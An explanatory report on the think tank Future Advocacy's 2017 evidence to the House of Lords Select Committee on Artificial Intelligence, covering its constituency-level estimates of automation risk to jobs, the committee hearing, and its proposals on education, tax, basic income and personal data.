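# Future Advocacy's evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2017

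## What was the Lords inquiry, and how did Future Advocacy take part?

In 2017 and 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the United Kingdom's Parliament, examined the economic, ethical and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). It heard from technology companies, universities, regulators, ministers, campaign groups and think tanks. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its conclusions in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018). Future Advocacy, a London think tank, sent the committee a written submission, and its founder, Olly Buston, answered members' questions in public on 14 November 2017.

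### The committee and its powers

The House of Lords appoints select committees to investigate a subject and report back. Some are permanent, but the AI committee was set up for a single inquiry with a deadline. Lord Clement-Jones chaired it, and the other twelve members included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the science writer Viscount Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford.

A Lords select committee can gather evidence, publish it and recommend action, but it cannot make law, spend public money or give orders to a minister. If a recommendation needs legislation, somebody has to introduce a bill in Parliament and both Houses have to consider it. The 74 numbered conclusions and recommendations at the end of the committee's report are therefore mostly requests to the government and public bodies. In one of them, the committee calls for a global summit in London by the end of 2019, which it could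 not convene itself.

The House of Lords appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017 and gave it until 31 March 2018 to report. On 19 July the committee invited written evidence from anyone in its four-page *Call for evidence* (2017). Respondents had until 6 September, a period of seven weeks that fell mostly in the summer holidays. The opening page of the *Call for evidence* set an absolute maximum of six sides of A4, but the instructions at the end called six pages a strong preference and asked anyone who went over to add a one-page summary.

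The committee received 223 pieces of written evidence and, between October and December, heard from 57 witnesses in 22 oral evidence sessions. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind, the BBC, and researchers and start-ups in Cambridge. They met smaller companies at the trade body techUK and took a lesson in programming a neural network. The report was ordered to be printed on 13 March 2018, within the original time limit, but the committee did not publish it until 16 April.

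Anyone may submit written evidence, and the committee decides whether to accept it. A submission becomes the committee's property, and the committee may publish it at any stage. Its authors may also publish it once they are told it has been accepted, provided they say they wrote it for the committee. Witnesses give oral evidence by invitation, usually in public at Westminster, and Parliament broadcasts the session.

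### What the committee asked

The call for evidence that Future Advocacy and the other respondents answered contained eleven questions. The first two were about the current state of AI, its likely development over the next 5, 10 and 20 years, and whether the excitement about it was justified. The next two were about how the public could best prepare for wider use of AI, and who was gaining most and least from it. The fifth was about whether anyone should try to improve public understanding of AI.

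On industry, the committee asked which sectors stood to benefit from AI and what to do about large corporations whose control of data gave them a near-monopoly. It then asked about ethical implications, and when "black boxing", its term for systems whose workings are not transparent, might be acceptable. The tenth question was about the role of government, including whether AI needed regulation and, if so, what kind. The last was about what could be learned from other countries and international organisations.

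The committee's questions covered some subjects more fully than others. Data and regulation each had their own question. Jobs, education and retraining appeared only in a note under the question about preparing the public, together with the "potential need for more significant social policy changes", the closest the list came to mentioning tax or welfare reform. Safety was a single word in a note under the ethics question, between consent and diversity. The committee asked for "pragmatic solutions" with practical examples and did not expect answers to every question, so an organisation could use its six pages to address its particular interest.

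The committee also asked respondents how they defined AI, since it had not yet settled on a definition. In its report, it adopted the one in the government's industrial strategy of November 2017: technologies that perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating languages. Unless it stated otherwise, it meant "narrow" systems that do particular tasks, not machines with the full range of human abilities. Evidence was due in September, before that definition was published.

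### Future Advocacy in 2017

Buston, the founder and chief executive of Future Advocacy, told the committee that it was a think tank working at home and abroad on "maximising the opportunities and minimising the risks" of AI, according to UK Parliament's transcript of the hearing. Future Advocacy also ran an annual poll on public attitudes to AI.

His background was in campaigning and politics. ITU's *Olly Buston*, a short profile from the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists seven years as a director of ONE, which campaigns against extreme poverty. It also lists periods running the anti-slavery movement Walk Free, serving as an executive director of the Labour Party, and leading Oxfam International's global education campaign from Washington. Board Agenda's *Olly Buston*, a contributor page from a magazine for company directors, adds that he was a key architect of Make Poverty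 History, the 2005 campaign on aid, debt and trade. This career suggests he knew how to bring a subject to politicians' attention, but nothing in either profile suggests training in labour economics or computer science. That matters because Future Advocacy's case rests on forecasts about employment.

The ITU and Board Agenda profiles both call Future Advocacy a "think tank and consultancy", but Buston described it to the committee only as a think tank. A reader weighing its policy evidence would want to know who its consultancy clients were. Neither profile names any, or gives the organisation's income or staff size.

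Future Advocacy's main publication before the inquiry was "An Intelligent Future?", which Buston wrote in 2016. It discussed what governments could do to get the benefits of AI while limiting the harm, and covered the risks of disruption to employment, the analysis of personal data, and the replacement of humans in military decisions. According to *An intelligent future?*, a summary by Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign against autonomous weapons, the publication included a UK survey in which 50 percent of respondents supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

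### The written submission

The second appendix to the committee's report lists everyone who gave evidence. Future Advocacy's entry has the reference number AIC0121 and two asterisks, which mark witnesses who gave both written and oral evidence. A search found no readable copy of the written evidence, so this account of Future Advocacy's arguments relies on the hearing transcript and the organisation's own publications.

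Future Advocacy has one number against its name in the list, while some organisations have more than one. The British Standards Institution and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre, each have two. The chairman told witnesses on 14 November that they were welcome to send supplementary written evidence afterwards. The single entry suggests that Future Advocacy did not, or at least that the committee did not register a second document.

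Future Advocacy published its constituency study, which estimated the share of jobs at high risk of automation in each parliamentary seat, in mid-October 2017. If it met the deadline of 6 September, it wrote to the committee nearly six weeks before that study came out. In that case, AIC0121 could have previewed the findings but not cited the published study. The submission and Buston's answers in November may therefore have differed in their argument or evidence.

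### The all-party group on AI

Before he appeared before the committee, Buston spoke at an evening meeting of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) on 16 October 2017. He was one of eight speakers, and 131 participants attended the meeting in a House of Lords committee room. APPG AI's account of the meeting, *Inequality, Education, Skills, and Jobs* (2017), records that he spoke about the scale of disruption in job markets and announced the constituency study, due out the next day. He hoped that local figures would help people relate to the prospect of unemployment through technology.

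The group called this an "evidence giving" meeting, but it was separate from the Lords inquiry, and what Buston said there was not evidence to the select committee. Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary activity, explains on its *Artificial Intelligence APPG* page that all-party groups are informal associations of members of both Houses with a shared interest and have no official status within Parliament.

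Some members of the select committee were also officers of the all-party group, though. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the committee, co-chaired the group with Stephen Metcalfe, a member of the House of Commons, and chaired its meeting on 16 October. The Bishop of Oxford was the group's treasurer, and Lord Holmes of Richmond was one of its vice-chairs. So Lord Clement-Jones already knew of the constituency study when Buston appeared before the committee four weeks later. During the hearing he said to Buston, "you have started a debate with your report, have you not?"

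The October meeting may not have led to the November invitation. Of the eight speakers that evening, only Buston and Peter McOwan, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, gave oral evidence to the select committee. Future Advocacy had also written to the committee, probably before the October meeting, and the committee may have invited Buston because of that alone.

### The hearing of 14 November 2017

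The committee took Buston's evidence in its eleventh session, at 3.30 pm on a Tuesday in Committee Room 4A of the Palace of Westminster. Eleven of the thirteen members attended; the transcript does not list Baroness Bakewell or Lord Puttnam.

Two professors, Dame Henrietta Moore and Richard Susskind, sat beside him. Moore directed the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London, which studies how societies might flourish. Susskind advised the Lord Chief Justice on technology. He had written a doctorate on AI and law in the 1980s and, with his son Daniel, *The Future of the Professions*, a book about machines taking over professional work. Susskind and Future Advocacy had also sent in written evidence, but Moore had not.

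The session was public and streamed live online. Lord Clement-Jones explained at the start that each witness would receive the verbatim transcript a few days later and could correct errors. UK Parliament's transcript is therefore a good record of what Buston was prepared to stand by, and the best source on Future Advocacy's part in the inquiry.

The witnesses also had to answer quickly. UK Parliament's *The impact of artificial intelligence on jobs and consumers* (2017), the notice of the session, lists a second panel, from Ocado, Fujitsu and Dyson, in the same room at half past four. That left an hour for three witnesses and nine numbered questions after the introductions, or a little over two minutes per witness per question, including the time members took to ask. Discussion of the first question, on how AI was changing work, ran so long that the chairman apologised to three members still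 waiting to speak and moved to the next question. Later he cut Buston off partway through a point about data because another member was about to raise the subject.

Committee members asked about changes to work, the reliability of job forecasts, inequality between regions, how companies were adopting AI, what the government should do about the labour market, schools, public awareness and personal data. They finished by asking each witness for one recommendation. They did not ask about autonomous weapons, on which Future Advocacy had polled the public the year before, or about the safety of advanced systems. Law and regulation hardly came up either. In his final answer, Susskind listed privacy, competition, intellectual property and crime as areas where AI raised profound legal issues, and said the session had "not raised these at all". Because the committee chose the topics, Buston's silence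 on a subject that afternoon is weak evidence that Future Advocacy had no view on it, but members gave him several chances to explain what he thought about jobs and why.

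## What did Future Advocacy say about jobs, and how good was its evidence?

Lord Clement-Jones began the hearing by asking how AI was affecting work and what would change over the next 10 to 15 years. Buston answered first. According to UK Parliament's transcript, he thought machines could take over mainly repetitive tasks in predictable settings. He said the Industrial Revolution had automated physical tasks and an "intelligence revolution" was now automating intellectual ones. He cited research by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that existing technology could do more than 30 percent of the tasks in 60 percent of occupations. He expected automation to speed up because companies such as Google and IBM were investing heavily.

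Buston told the committee that researchers largely agreed that many jobs would disappear and that the disruption would be uneven, but disagreed about whether new jobs would make up for the losses. He could imagine a future in which machines did more of the work and people flourished. Without a large political effort, though, he expected more inequality and unemployment, and he thought no party had done enough to prepare for that.

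Future Advocacy's own research compared the risk of automation across constituencies. Buston told members that between 20 and 40 percent of jobs in each constituency were at high risk of automation by the early 2030s. He said many of the worst-affected seats were in the north and the Midlands, which had already been through industrial decline. He also suggested that Brexit and the election of Donald Trump were partly reactions against automation, but gave the committee no evidence for that. Pick, Chowdhury and Buston (2020) were more careful in *Automation and Britain's New Political Landscape*, Future Advocacy's update of the constituency study, where they wrote that it was too early to suggest a causal link between digitisation and voting patterns.

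### Where the risk estimates came from

Future Advocacy took its figures for how likely jobs were to be automated from PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017). In that article, two of the accountancy firm's specialists tried to resolve a disagreement between two earlier studies.

Carl-Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had published the first in 2013. Machine learning experts labelled a sample of occupations from an American database as automatable or not. An algorithm then used the features of each occupation to estimate its probability of computerisation. Frey and Osborne counted 70 percent or more as high risk. On that basis, 47 percent of jobs in the United States and about 35 percent in the UK were at high risk.

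In 2016 Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, objected that people with the same job title often do different things. They used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, and estimated only 10 percent for the UK.

PwC reproduced the OECD result from the same survey, then added more data, built its own algorithm and arrived at an estimate of 30 percent. It concluded that the OECD method had pushed too many jobs towards the middle of the risk scale, below the threshold.

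Three teams studying the same labour market, two of them using the same survey, estimated that 10, 30 and 35 percent of British jobs were at high risk. Buston told the committee that the OECD and PwC had improved on Frey and Osborne's method, but in that answer he did not mention that the OECD's figure was a third of PwC's. If the constituency study had used the OECD's figure instead of PwC's, and every industry's risk fell in the same proportion, the range across seats would drop from roughly 22–39 percent to roughly 7–13 percent.

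### From industries to constituencies

Pick and colleagues give the full calculation. Their notes cite a message from the House of Commons Library dated 13 September 2017, so they probably reused the method from the original study. The date also means Future Advocacy was still checking its data on farm jobs a week after the committee's deadline for written evidence.

The first step was to find out how many people worked in each industry in each constituency, using a survey of businesses by the Office for National Statistics. The second was to multiply each industry's workforce by PwC's national estimate of the share of its jobs at high risk. Adding up the results gave the number of high-risk jobs in the seat, and dividing by all the jobs there gave the percentage. This is a weighted average:

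$$R_c = \frac{\sum_i E_{c,i}\,p_i}{\sum_i E_{c,i}}$$

Here $E_{c,i}$ is the number of employees in industry $i$ in constituency $c$, and $p_i$ is PwC's estimate of the share of that industry's jobs at high risk of automation, which is the same in every constituency.

Heywood and Middleton, in Greater Manchester, shows how it works. Pick and colleagues give rounded employment figures for four of its industries, to which PwC's percentages can be applied:

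| Industry | Employees | High-risk share | Jobs at high risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transport | 6,000 | 56.4% | 3,384 |
| Manufacturing | 5,000 | 46.4% | 2,320 |
| Retail | 3,500 | 44.0% | 1,540 |
| Business administration and support | 4,500 | 37.4% | 1,683 |
| **These four industries** | **19,000** | **47.0%** | **8,927** |

The estimate for the whole seat is lower, at 39 percent, because other people there work in safer industries. For example, PwC's figure is 8.5 percent for education and 17 percent for health and social work. If another 10,000 people worked in industries with an average of 24 percent, the estimate for the seat would be 39 percent. Applying the same formula to PwC's employment shares for the whole country gives 30 percent, which matches PwC's national estimate.

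In the 2017 study, the highest figure was for the constituency of Hayes and Harlington in west London, which contains Heathrow airport and its warehousing and driving jobs. According to a Guardian report archived by News Sniffer, the constituency had 92,150 employees in 2015, of whom 36,170, or 39.3 percent, were at high risk of automation. *These Are The Areas That Are Most At Risk From Job Automation* (McCall, 2017) lists Edinburgh South as the lowest, at 21.8 percent. Buston rounded this range outwards to "between 20 per cent and 40 per cent".

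Future Advocacy's study covered 632 constituencies, leaving out Northern Ireland's 18 because the business survey has no figures for them. Tech Monitor reported that the study covered England, Scotland and Wales, and Pick and colleagues confirm this. The Week's *Robots to replace one in five workers by 2030* instead referred to "the UK's 650 constituencies", and the study's own title also mentions UK constituencies.

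### What the method leaves out

The highest and lowest seats in McCall's list fit Buston's account of the north and the Midlands less well than one might expect. Of the five highest, only North Warwickshire is in either region. Two are in west London, one is Crawley, beside Gatwick airport, and one is in north Wales. Two of the five lowest, Liverpool West Derby and Wirral West, are in the north-west of England. Ten seats out of 632 are too few to test his claim, and the 2020 update gives it some support. Pick and colleagues estimated that 32 percent of jobs were at high risk in the 24 "red wall" seats, traditionally Labour constituencies that the Conservatives won in 2019, against 27 percent nationally. That difference is modest, and the difference between medium-sized towns and the largest cities was only two and a half percentage points.

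The survey goes to employers, so it counts jobs by where the business is, and many people who work at Heathrow live elsewhere. McCall wrote that people *living* in Hayes and Harlington would be the most affected, but the figures do not show this. An MP could not use them to work out how many constituents' jobs were at risk.

The larger weakness is that the formula treats every job in an industry as equally exposed wherever it is. It applies the same 32.2 percent to an investment bank in the City of London and an insurance call centre in a northern town. PwC's international comparisons suggest this could be misleading. PwC estimated that 61 percent of finance jobs in the United States were at high risk, nearly twice the British figure, largely because more American finance workers did routine retail work and had less education. In PwC's results, workers' risk varied most by education. It found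 that 46 percent of those with GCSEs (the exams English pupils take at about 16) or less were at high risk, compared with 12 percent of graduates. If workers in poorer towns have fewer qualifications than people in the same industry elsewhere, the constituency study may have understated the regional gap that Buston was worried about.

Pick and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say that an area's mix of industries may not be the most important factor. They also left out farming and some self-employed people because they lacked reliable data.

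Their results also changed considerably. Heywood and Middleton was not among the five highest seats in 2017, so its figure was then no more than 36.8 percent. By 2020 it was 39 percent and had replaced Hayes and Harlington at the top. The authors used the same PwC percentages both times, so the change came from the employment data, not from progress in AI. The update also wrongly gives 17 percent of Britain's 3.9 million health jobs as 66,000, when the correct figure is about 660,000.

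The calculation leaves out new jobs. PwC had estimated in earlier work with Frey that about 6 percent of British jobs in 2013, and about 10 percent of those in London, were of a kind that did not exist in 1990. It expected a bigger gain from higher productivity, which would raise incomes and therefore spending on services that are hard to automate. PwC thought the net effect on employment could be positive or negative. Since new kinds of work tend to cluster in cities, counting them might widen the gap between regions even if the country lost no jobs overall.

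The formula also leaves out the pace of adoption. PwC was estimating what machines would be technically able to do by the early 2030s. Employers might still prefer people if wages were low, and driverless vehicles could not be adopted until somebody decided who was liable for accidents. PwC (2018) repeated that a job at high risk was not certain to be automated.

Some press coverage lost that distinction. Left Foot Forward's *Here's how automation will take up to 40 per cent* presented the top of the range as a forecast for the whole country. Other outlets wrote that one in five jobs was at risk, which was close to the figure for the least exposed constituency. Future Advocacy did not always keep to the distinction either. Pick and colleagues list the industries that "will be hit hardest", although they had only estimated which jobs machines could do.

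### What the public thought

Future Advocacy published an opinion poll alongside the study. YouGov questioned 2,108 UK adults online between 29 September and 2 October 2017 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *The Impact of AI in Welsh Constituencies* (2018) reports that 7 percent were worried that AI would replace their current job role, and 28 percent that it would replace jobs in their local area. Workplace Insight's *One-fifth of UK jobs under threat from automation* (2017) splits the 7 percent into 2 percent who were very worried and 5 percent who were fairly worried, and describes the question as being about replacement by "a machine".

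Future Advocacy took this as a sign that people had not noticed what was coming, but there are other explanations. The sample covered all adults, including pensioners and others with no job to lose, so 7 percent probably understates the concern among workers. In a separate YouGov survey of over 1,000 workers, reported by About Manchester, 23 percent were worried that their current job might no longer be needed, although that question was also broader, since a job can disappear without AI replacing the person who does it. Someone who expected to retire or change jobs before the 2030s could also accept PwC's estimate and still not be worried in 2017.

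People seem to have gone on expecting automation to threaten other people's jobs more than their own. In *Britons think artificial intelligence will cost jobs but not their own*, Smith reports a later YouGov poll in which 64 percent of Britons expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created. Only 25 percent of workers thought machines would mainly do jobs like theirs in 30 years' time.

At a later session with the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter, the computer scientist Peter McOwan and the historian David Edgerton, one witness told the committee that the problem was "elite understanding of technical change", not the public. The transcript attributes the remark to Spiegelhalter, but it may well have been Edgerton's, because the transcript then records a different recommendation from Spiegelhalter and none from Edgerton.

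### The challenges from Ridley and Susskind

At the hearing, Viscount Ridley objected that people had been giving "bloodcurdling warnings" about automation since the threshing machine. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had predicted that computers in factories would bring an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty", and a commission had told President Johnson much the same in 1964. Ridley said employment had grown throughout, and asked why this time should be different.

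Susskind answered that new jobs would appear, but that machines would increasingly be able to do those as well. He expected the 2020s to be a decade of "redeployment rather than unemployment" and thought the serious shortage of work would come in the 2030s or 2040s. Moore expected many new jobs over the next 20 years and was more concerned about their quality and about who would get the wealth that machines created.

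Buston, by contrast, said that earlier automation had done great harm before societies adjusted, and that one could see fascism, communism and the Second World War as partly the result of inequalities from the Industrial Revolution. Ridley interrupted to ask what had been fair about the 18th century. Buston replied that he was no historian of the period but that there had perhaps been an equilibrium, which industry disrupted, and admitted that this "may be quite a weak answer."

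Buston's answer replaced a question about employment with a very large claim about the causes of a world war. The PwC article on which his study relied contained a better answer. Economists have generally held that the Luddites, the textile workers who resisted new machinery in the early 19th century, were wrong about the long run but right about their own livelihoods. Ridley's examples show that total employment recovered and grew, but not what happened to the people or towns that lost the original jobs, which was Buston's main concern.

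When Lord Levene asked how robust job forecasts were, Susskind said he found many of them "entirely unreliable". He objected to the method of dividing a job into tasks and asking which ones a machine could do, because technology often produces the result people want in a different way. Patients want health, for example, and non-invasive treatment might one day provide it without a surgeon or a robot copying one. If he was right, PwC's percentages could be badly wrong in either direction, and the low ones for graduates and professionals would deserve particular suspicion. Moore agreed that the predictions were "evidence light" but thought policymakers had to work with what they had. She singled out Buston's work on particular places as important.

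Buston conceded most of this. He said everyone was "feeling our way", and that looking at individual constituencies added further uncertainty because the samples were smaller. He still thought the question worth asking, since a 55-year-old long-distance driver in Texas would care more about his job than about the design of a new society. He called it "meaningless" to stop at Hayes and Harlington's place in the ranking. The next step, he said, was to bring politicians and local employers together and ask those who hired and fired what they planned to do.

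That is a reasonable defence of the study as a way to start a conversation, but it is harder to reconcile with ranking constituencies to a tenth of a percentage point. The main problem, more than small samples, was that Future Advocacy applied a national average to warehouses and offices it had not examined. Even a perfect count of every job in Hayes and Harlington would not have fixed this.

### What has happened to jobs since

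The study's estimates run to the early 2030s, so nobody can yet say whether they were right. Later forecasts and the labour market offer some clues. Lewis Silkin's *The potential impact of artificial intelligence on UK employment* (2021) summarises a PwC report for the business department that estimated that 7 percent of existing jobs faced a high probability of automation within five years. In 2024 another Lords committee, on communications and digital matters, examined large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Building's *Lords report downplays new tech's potential to disrupt labour market* quotes its finding that there was no "plausible evidence of imminent widespread AI‑induced unemployment".

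By 2026 there were signs that hiring was changing, but the cause was uncertain. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) cites a McKinsey analysis in which job adverts fell by 38 percent between 2022 and 2025 in occupations highly exposed to AI, and by 21 percent in those with low exposure. The number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44 percent in a single year. But rising interest rates hit many of the same industries over the same period. Hospitality, which has little exposure to AI, accounted for 53 percent of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. Danish researchers with detailed records found no measurable effect of AI adoption on earnings or hours. The government concluded that the evidence did not show that AI was the cause.

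More recent estimates show a different geography from the one Buston described. Dwan-O'Reilly (2026), in *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*, estimated that generative AI could automate some tasks in the roles of at least 46 percent of London's workers, compared with 38 percent across the UK. London was the most exposed region, and more educated people were among the most exposed workers, the reverse of PwC's pattern in 2017. The two sets of figures measure different things, since a worker who hands over some tasks may keep the job, and Dwan-O'Reilly found few reported cuts in headcount so far. Even so, a constituency map based on the newer estimates would give much more weight to finance, professional services and office work. Dwan-O'Reilly based the estimates on what models could do in early 2025 and warned that such measures become outdated quickly.

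Frey, whose work with Osborne had started this line of research, told MPs in July 2026 that AI was not yet having much effect on labour markets, apart from pockets such as translation and coding (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He expected a greater effect on knowledge work relatively soon, partly because AI might allow firms to move accounting jobs from London to cheaper cities such as Manila. He said outright automation of transport and logistics, the industries that had put Hayes and Harlington at the top of Future Advocacy's list, would probably take longer because companies would first have to reorganise the work.

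## What did it ask for on education, tax, data, regulation and safety?

Under Buston's forecast, the government had about 15 years to prepare, and he told the committee it was "definitely not too early" to start. According to UK Parliament's transcript, his proposals dealt mainly with schools, support for the worst-hit places, tax and personal data. Most were requests for research, trials or a policy document, and he gave no costs for any of them.

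### Education

When Lord Holmes asked Buston for a single recommendation, Buston chose "transformation of the education and training system", starting with a White Paper, which sets out government policy before legislation.

He had already told Lord Swinfen that schools were definitely not preparing children for a world with AI. In the short term he wanted far more teaching of science, technology, engineering and maths, which he called the knee-jerk response, though correct at one level. He said girls needed particular encouragement because men dominated the technology sector. In the long run he expected people to keep jobs that required creativity, empathy, interpersonal skills or great dexterity for longest, so he thought schools should develop those abilities as well. He also wanted pupils to become resilient and able to direct their own learning, because they would have to keep adapting.

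Buston thought this had to begin early. He said it was very hard to teach a 44-year-old to be creative and pretty hard to teach a secondary school pupil. He offered no research to support that. The dates fit his forecast, since a child who started primary school in September 2017 would turn 18 in 2030 or 2031. But most people who will be working in the early 2030s had already left school by 2017. A warehouse worker who was 30 when Buston spoke would be 45 in 2032, and a better primary curriculum would not help him. Retraining mattered more for the workers in the constituency study, and at the hearing Buston said little about it beyond calling for lifelong learning.

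In 2018, Future Advocacy added to its proposals in *AI and jobs*, an article for the United Nations programme AI for Good that was not evidence to the committee. The organisation suggested that governments help businesses retrain their employees, and that they encourage ethnic minorities as well as women to train in AI.

Susskind's evidence raises a problem for the long-run part of the plan. He told members that a machine could already tell a fake smile from a genuine one more accurately than any person, and that machines would probably learn to respond appropriately to emotions without feeling anything. He wanted universities to produce people who could build the new systems instead of competing with them. Buston claimed only that jobs needing empathy would last longest, so both men could be right, although they would design different courses.

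A White Paper from Westminster would also have been limited mainly to England, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own schools, but Future Advocacy's estimates covered Scotland and Wales as well.

### Regions and call centres

Lord Giddens asked whether the government should already be planning for AI's effects on the labour market. Buston wanted the government to pay for more detailed research on who would lose from automation, and then to draw up regional strategies. These would combine investment with financial and psychological support for people who lost their jobs.

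His example was call centres, which he estimated employed about a million people, many of them in former industrial areas. He accepted that experts disagreed about when software would be able to do the work. Once it could, he thought many of the jobs might go, because the market was so competitive that if one company cut its costs by replacing staff, its rivals would have to do the same or lose business. Employment could therefore hold steady for years and then fall quickly.

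This is a better argument for planning ahead than the constituency study provides, because the study did not indicate whether jobs would disappear gradually or all at once. Research on particular sectors could also correct the study's main weakness, its reliance on national averages, because researchers would have to look at what call centre workers in a given town actually did. In *AI and jobs*, its article for AI for Good, Future Advocacy wanted the research to cover age, gender, education and social class as well as place and industry.

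Buston did not say who would qualify for the support. A company that closes a call centre may have automated it, moved it abroad or lost a contract, and its workers need help in each case. If a scheme covered only people who lost their jobs to automation, its administrators would have to establish the cause of every redundancy. A scheme for everyone who lost a job would be simpler and fairer, but it would depend much less on the research Buston was asking for.

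### Tax and universal basic income

The Bishop of Oxford had spent most of his life in Yorkshire, among communities recovering from the decline of mining and steel. He found the prospect of more inequality "chilling" and asked what the country should do to prepare. Buston replied by discussing tax and welfare.

Buston said that in the past capital had provided the infrastructure while labour did the work, but that in future capital would do the work too, in the form of robots and software. More of the country's income would then go to the owners of machines and less to wage earners. That would be a problem for a state that relied heavily on income tax, which he called the second-biggest source of tax revenue. It was in fact the biggest, which strengthens his argument. He added that income tax discouraged employers from hiring.

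For example, suppose a worker will do a job for £24,000 a year after tax, and tax takes a fifth of the salary. The employer has to pay £30,000. A machine that does the same work for £27,000 a year is cheaper, although without the tax the worker would have been. If the employer buys the machine, the state loses £6,000 in income tax and gains £570 in corporation tax, at the 2017 rate of 19 percent, on the employer's extra £3,000 of profit. The machine's manufacturer may also pay some tax, but not necessarily in Britain, and the state may have to support the worker.

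Buston asked the government to think about different tax models, but did not say what should replace the lost revenue. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had called for a tax on robots, but Buston thought Gates had mainly wanted to start a conversation. He pointed out that most automation was software, so it would be "a bit silly" to go round counting robots.

He was more positive about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work. He told members that the idea definitely had potential and that the government should pilot it. He also welcomed trials elsewhere, including one in Fife, although Fife and three other Scottish councils were then only studying whether a trial was feasible.

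Buston's reservation about a guaranteed income was that people get much of their sense of purpose from work, and a payment would not replace that. He thought this would need a new "social contract", a phrase he took up from Moore, but he did not explain what it would contain. A short local trial could show how people behave when they receive the payment while most of their neighbours still have jobs. It would reveal little about the places Buston was worried about, where the jobs had gone, or about how to fund payments to a whole country.

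Susskind had a more basic objection. He agreed that inequality was the great danger, but thought the problem lay in ownership, because a very small number of people and companies would own the data, software and hardware that produced most of the value. He said basic income and "a little bit of tax on a robot" did not begin to deal with that.

The objection is only partly fair to Buston, who had just dismissed a literal robot tax and described the same shift from labour to capital. A government could also tax the owners' profits heavily and share out the money without changing who owned anything. But it would have to keep collecting that tax from a few very powerful companies, some of which could move their profits abroad. Moore came closer to answering Susskind when she asked who would own the robots, and whether a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the public, could pay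 everyone a dividend.

Buston did not comment on the fund, but in his final answer he supported Moore's recommendation that the committee pay attention to how the country distributed the wealth from AI. In *AI and jobs*, Future Advocacy also moved towards Susskind's concern. It wanted tax and welfare policies to stop wealth from concentrating among the few companies that owned the machines, but it did not suggest that the public should own a share.

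### A "new deal on data"

Buston discussed personal data in an answer about public awareness before Lord St John asked whether companies should pay people for their data and how people could keep it safe.

Buston talked about consent rather than payment. He described a "slightly farcical social dance" in which people tick a box without reading the form, the company knows they have not read it, and they know that the company knows. He said that a great deal of business relied on this, and that AI companies would not thrive until somebody fixed it. He added that, by default, people were in effect handing over their data for ever, and their friends' data too.

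Buston wanted governments, businesses and citizens to agree a new deal, under which people would consent to a specific use of their data for a specific period. A person might let a health app use her heart rate for six months to plan her exercise. The app could not sell the data to an insurer, or keep it after the six months, without asking her again. Buston saw that this could become "horrifically time-consuming" if people had to make hundreds of these decisions, so he suggested that software assistants might manage them. He thought blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep without a central owner, might help people release parts of their data for particular purposes.

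Buston also expected an economic benefit. Investors favoured companies with huge stores of data, but if individuals had more control, a company's value might come to depend more on the quality of its algorithms than on how much data it held. He introduced this as "not a very good answer". Earlier in the session he had said that a shortage of good data might be slowing the adoption of AI, and consent that kept expiring could make that shortage worse, particularly for small companies that had not yet collected any data.

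The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to take effect in May 2018, already covered part of the deal. It required organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and to keep it no longer than those purposes needed. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, who enforced data protection law, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that the regulation was a huge step forward in making companies account for their decisions. Buston did not mention it, so it is hard to tell how much further he wanted to go, but the software assistants were the newest part of his proposal.

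Buston's remark about friends' data points to a problem that assistants would not solve. Someone who uploads an address book gives away other people's details, and no setting on her own account can give consent for them. Machine learning creates another problem, because deleting a person's records when permission runs out does not remove their effect on a model the company has already trained on them. Buston did not say whether the company would have to retrain the model.

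Susskind doubted that paying people for their data was worthwhile, because of the cost of valuing each person's data. He thought the larger question was how to share the value that the machines created. Moore wanted schools to teach children about data and privacy.

### Growth, foreign talent and a minister for AI

Buston called himself "an absolute optimist" about AI and did not want to slow it down. He saw a huge opportunity for the economy and for public services such as health and education. He said the government should invest heavily through its industrial strategy, "pouring fuel on the fire" of Britain's computer scientists and technology companies. He also praised the government's recent AI review for its ideas on making the most of the opportunities.

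Universities and companies would also need to keep recruiting the best people from abroad after Brexit. Viscount Ridley suggested to Susskind that leaving the EU might help, since Britain could make it easier for technologists from the rest of the world to come. Susskind had raised this possibility but thought it was the worst time for ministers to be preoccupied with Brexit. Buston did not propose any specific visa or immigration rule.

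Buston's support for investment is in tension with his warnings about jobs, because public money that speeds up AI could also bring forward the losses in Hayes and Harlington or the call centres. The two positions are compatible if the government uses the gains to help the people who lose out, but it might not have the money to do so without the tax reform that he had left open.

Susskind recommended only one thing, a minister for artificial intelligence, perhaps in the Cabinet Office, who would encourage every department to use AI and think about its legal implications. Buston backed the idea. He said MPs had mentioned AI 19 times in the House of Commons in the previous year, more than ever before, and that the government, the opposition and the civil service were not grappling with it enough. A minister might have raised AI's profile, but neither witness said what powers the post would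 need to make other departments cooperate.

### Ethics, regulation and safety

Buston said almost nothing at the hearing about the ethics of AI beyond consent and the fair distribution of wealth. He did not mention accidents, the possibility of people losing control of advanced systems, or superintelligence (machines far more capable than any human). He also did not ask for a regulator or a new law on AI.

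Buston's session was about work, and the committee had other sessions for some of these subjects. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, had appeared before it in October. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, gave evidence later alongside the defence company Thales.

The committee's call for evidence covered both safety and regulation, so if Future Advocacy gave its views on either, it probably did so in its reply. Parliament has published the House of Lords' *Written evidence volume* (2018), but without a readable copy of Future Advocacy's submission (AIC0121), we can't tell which questions it answered.

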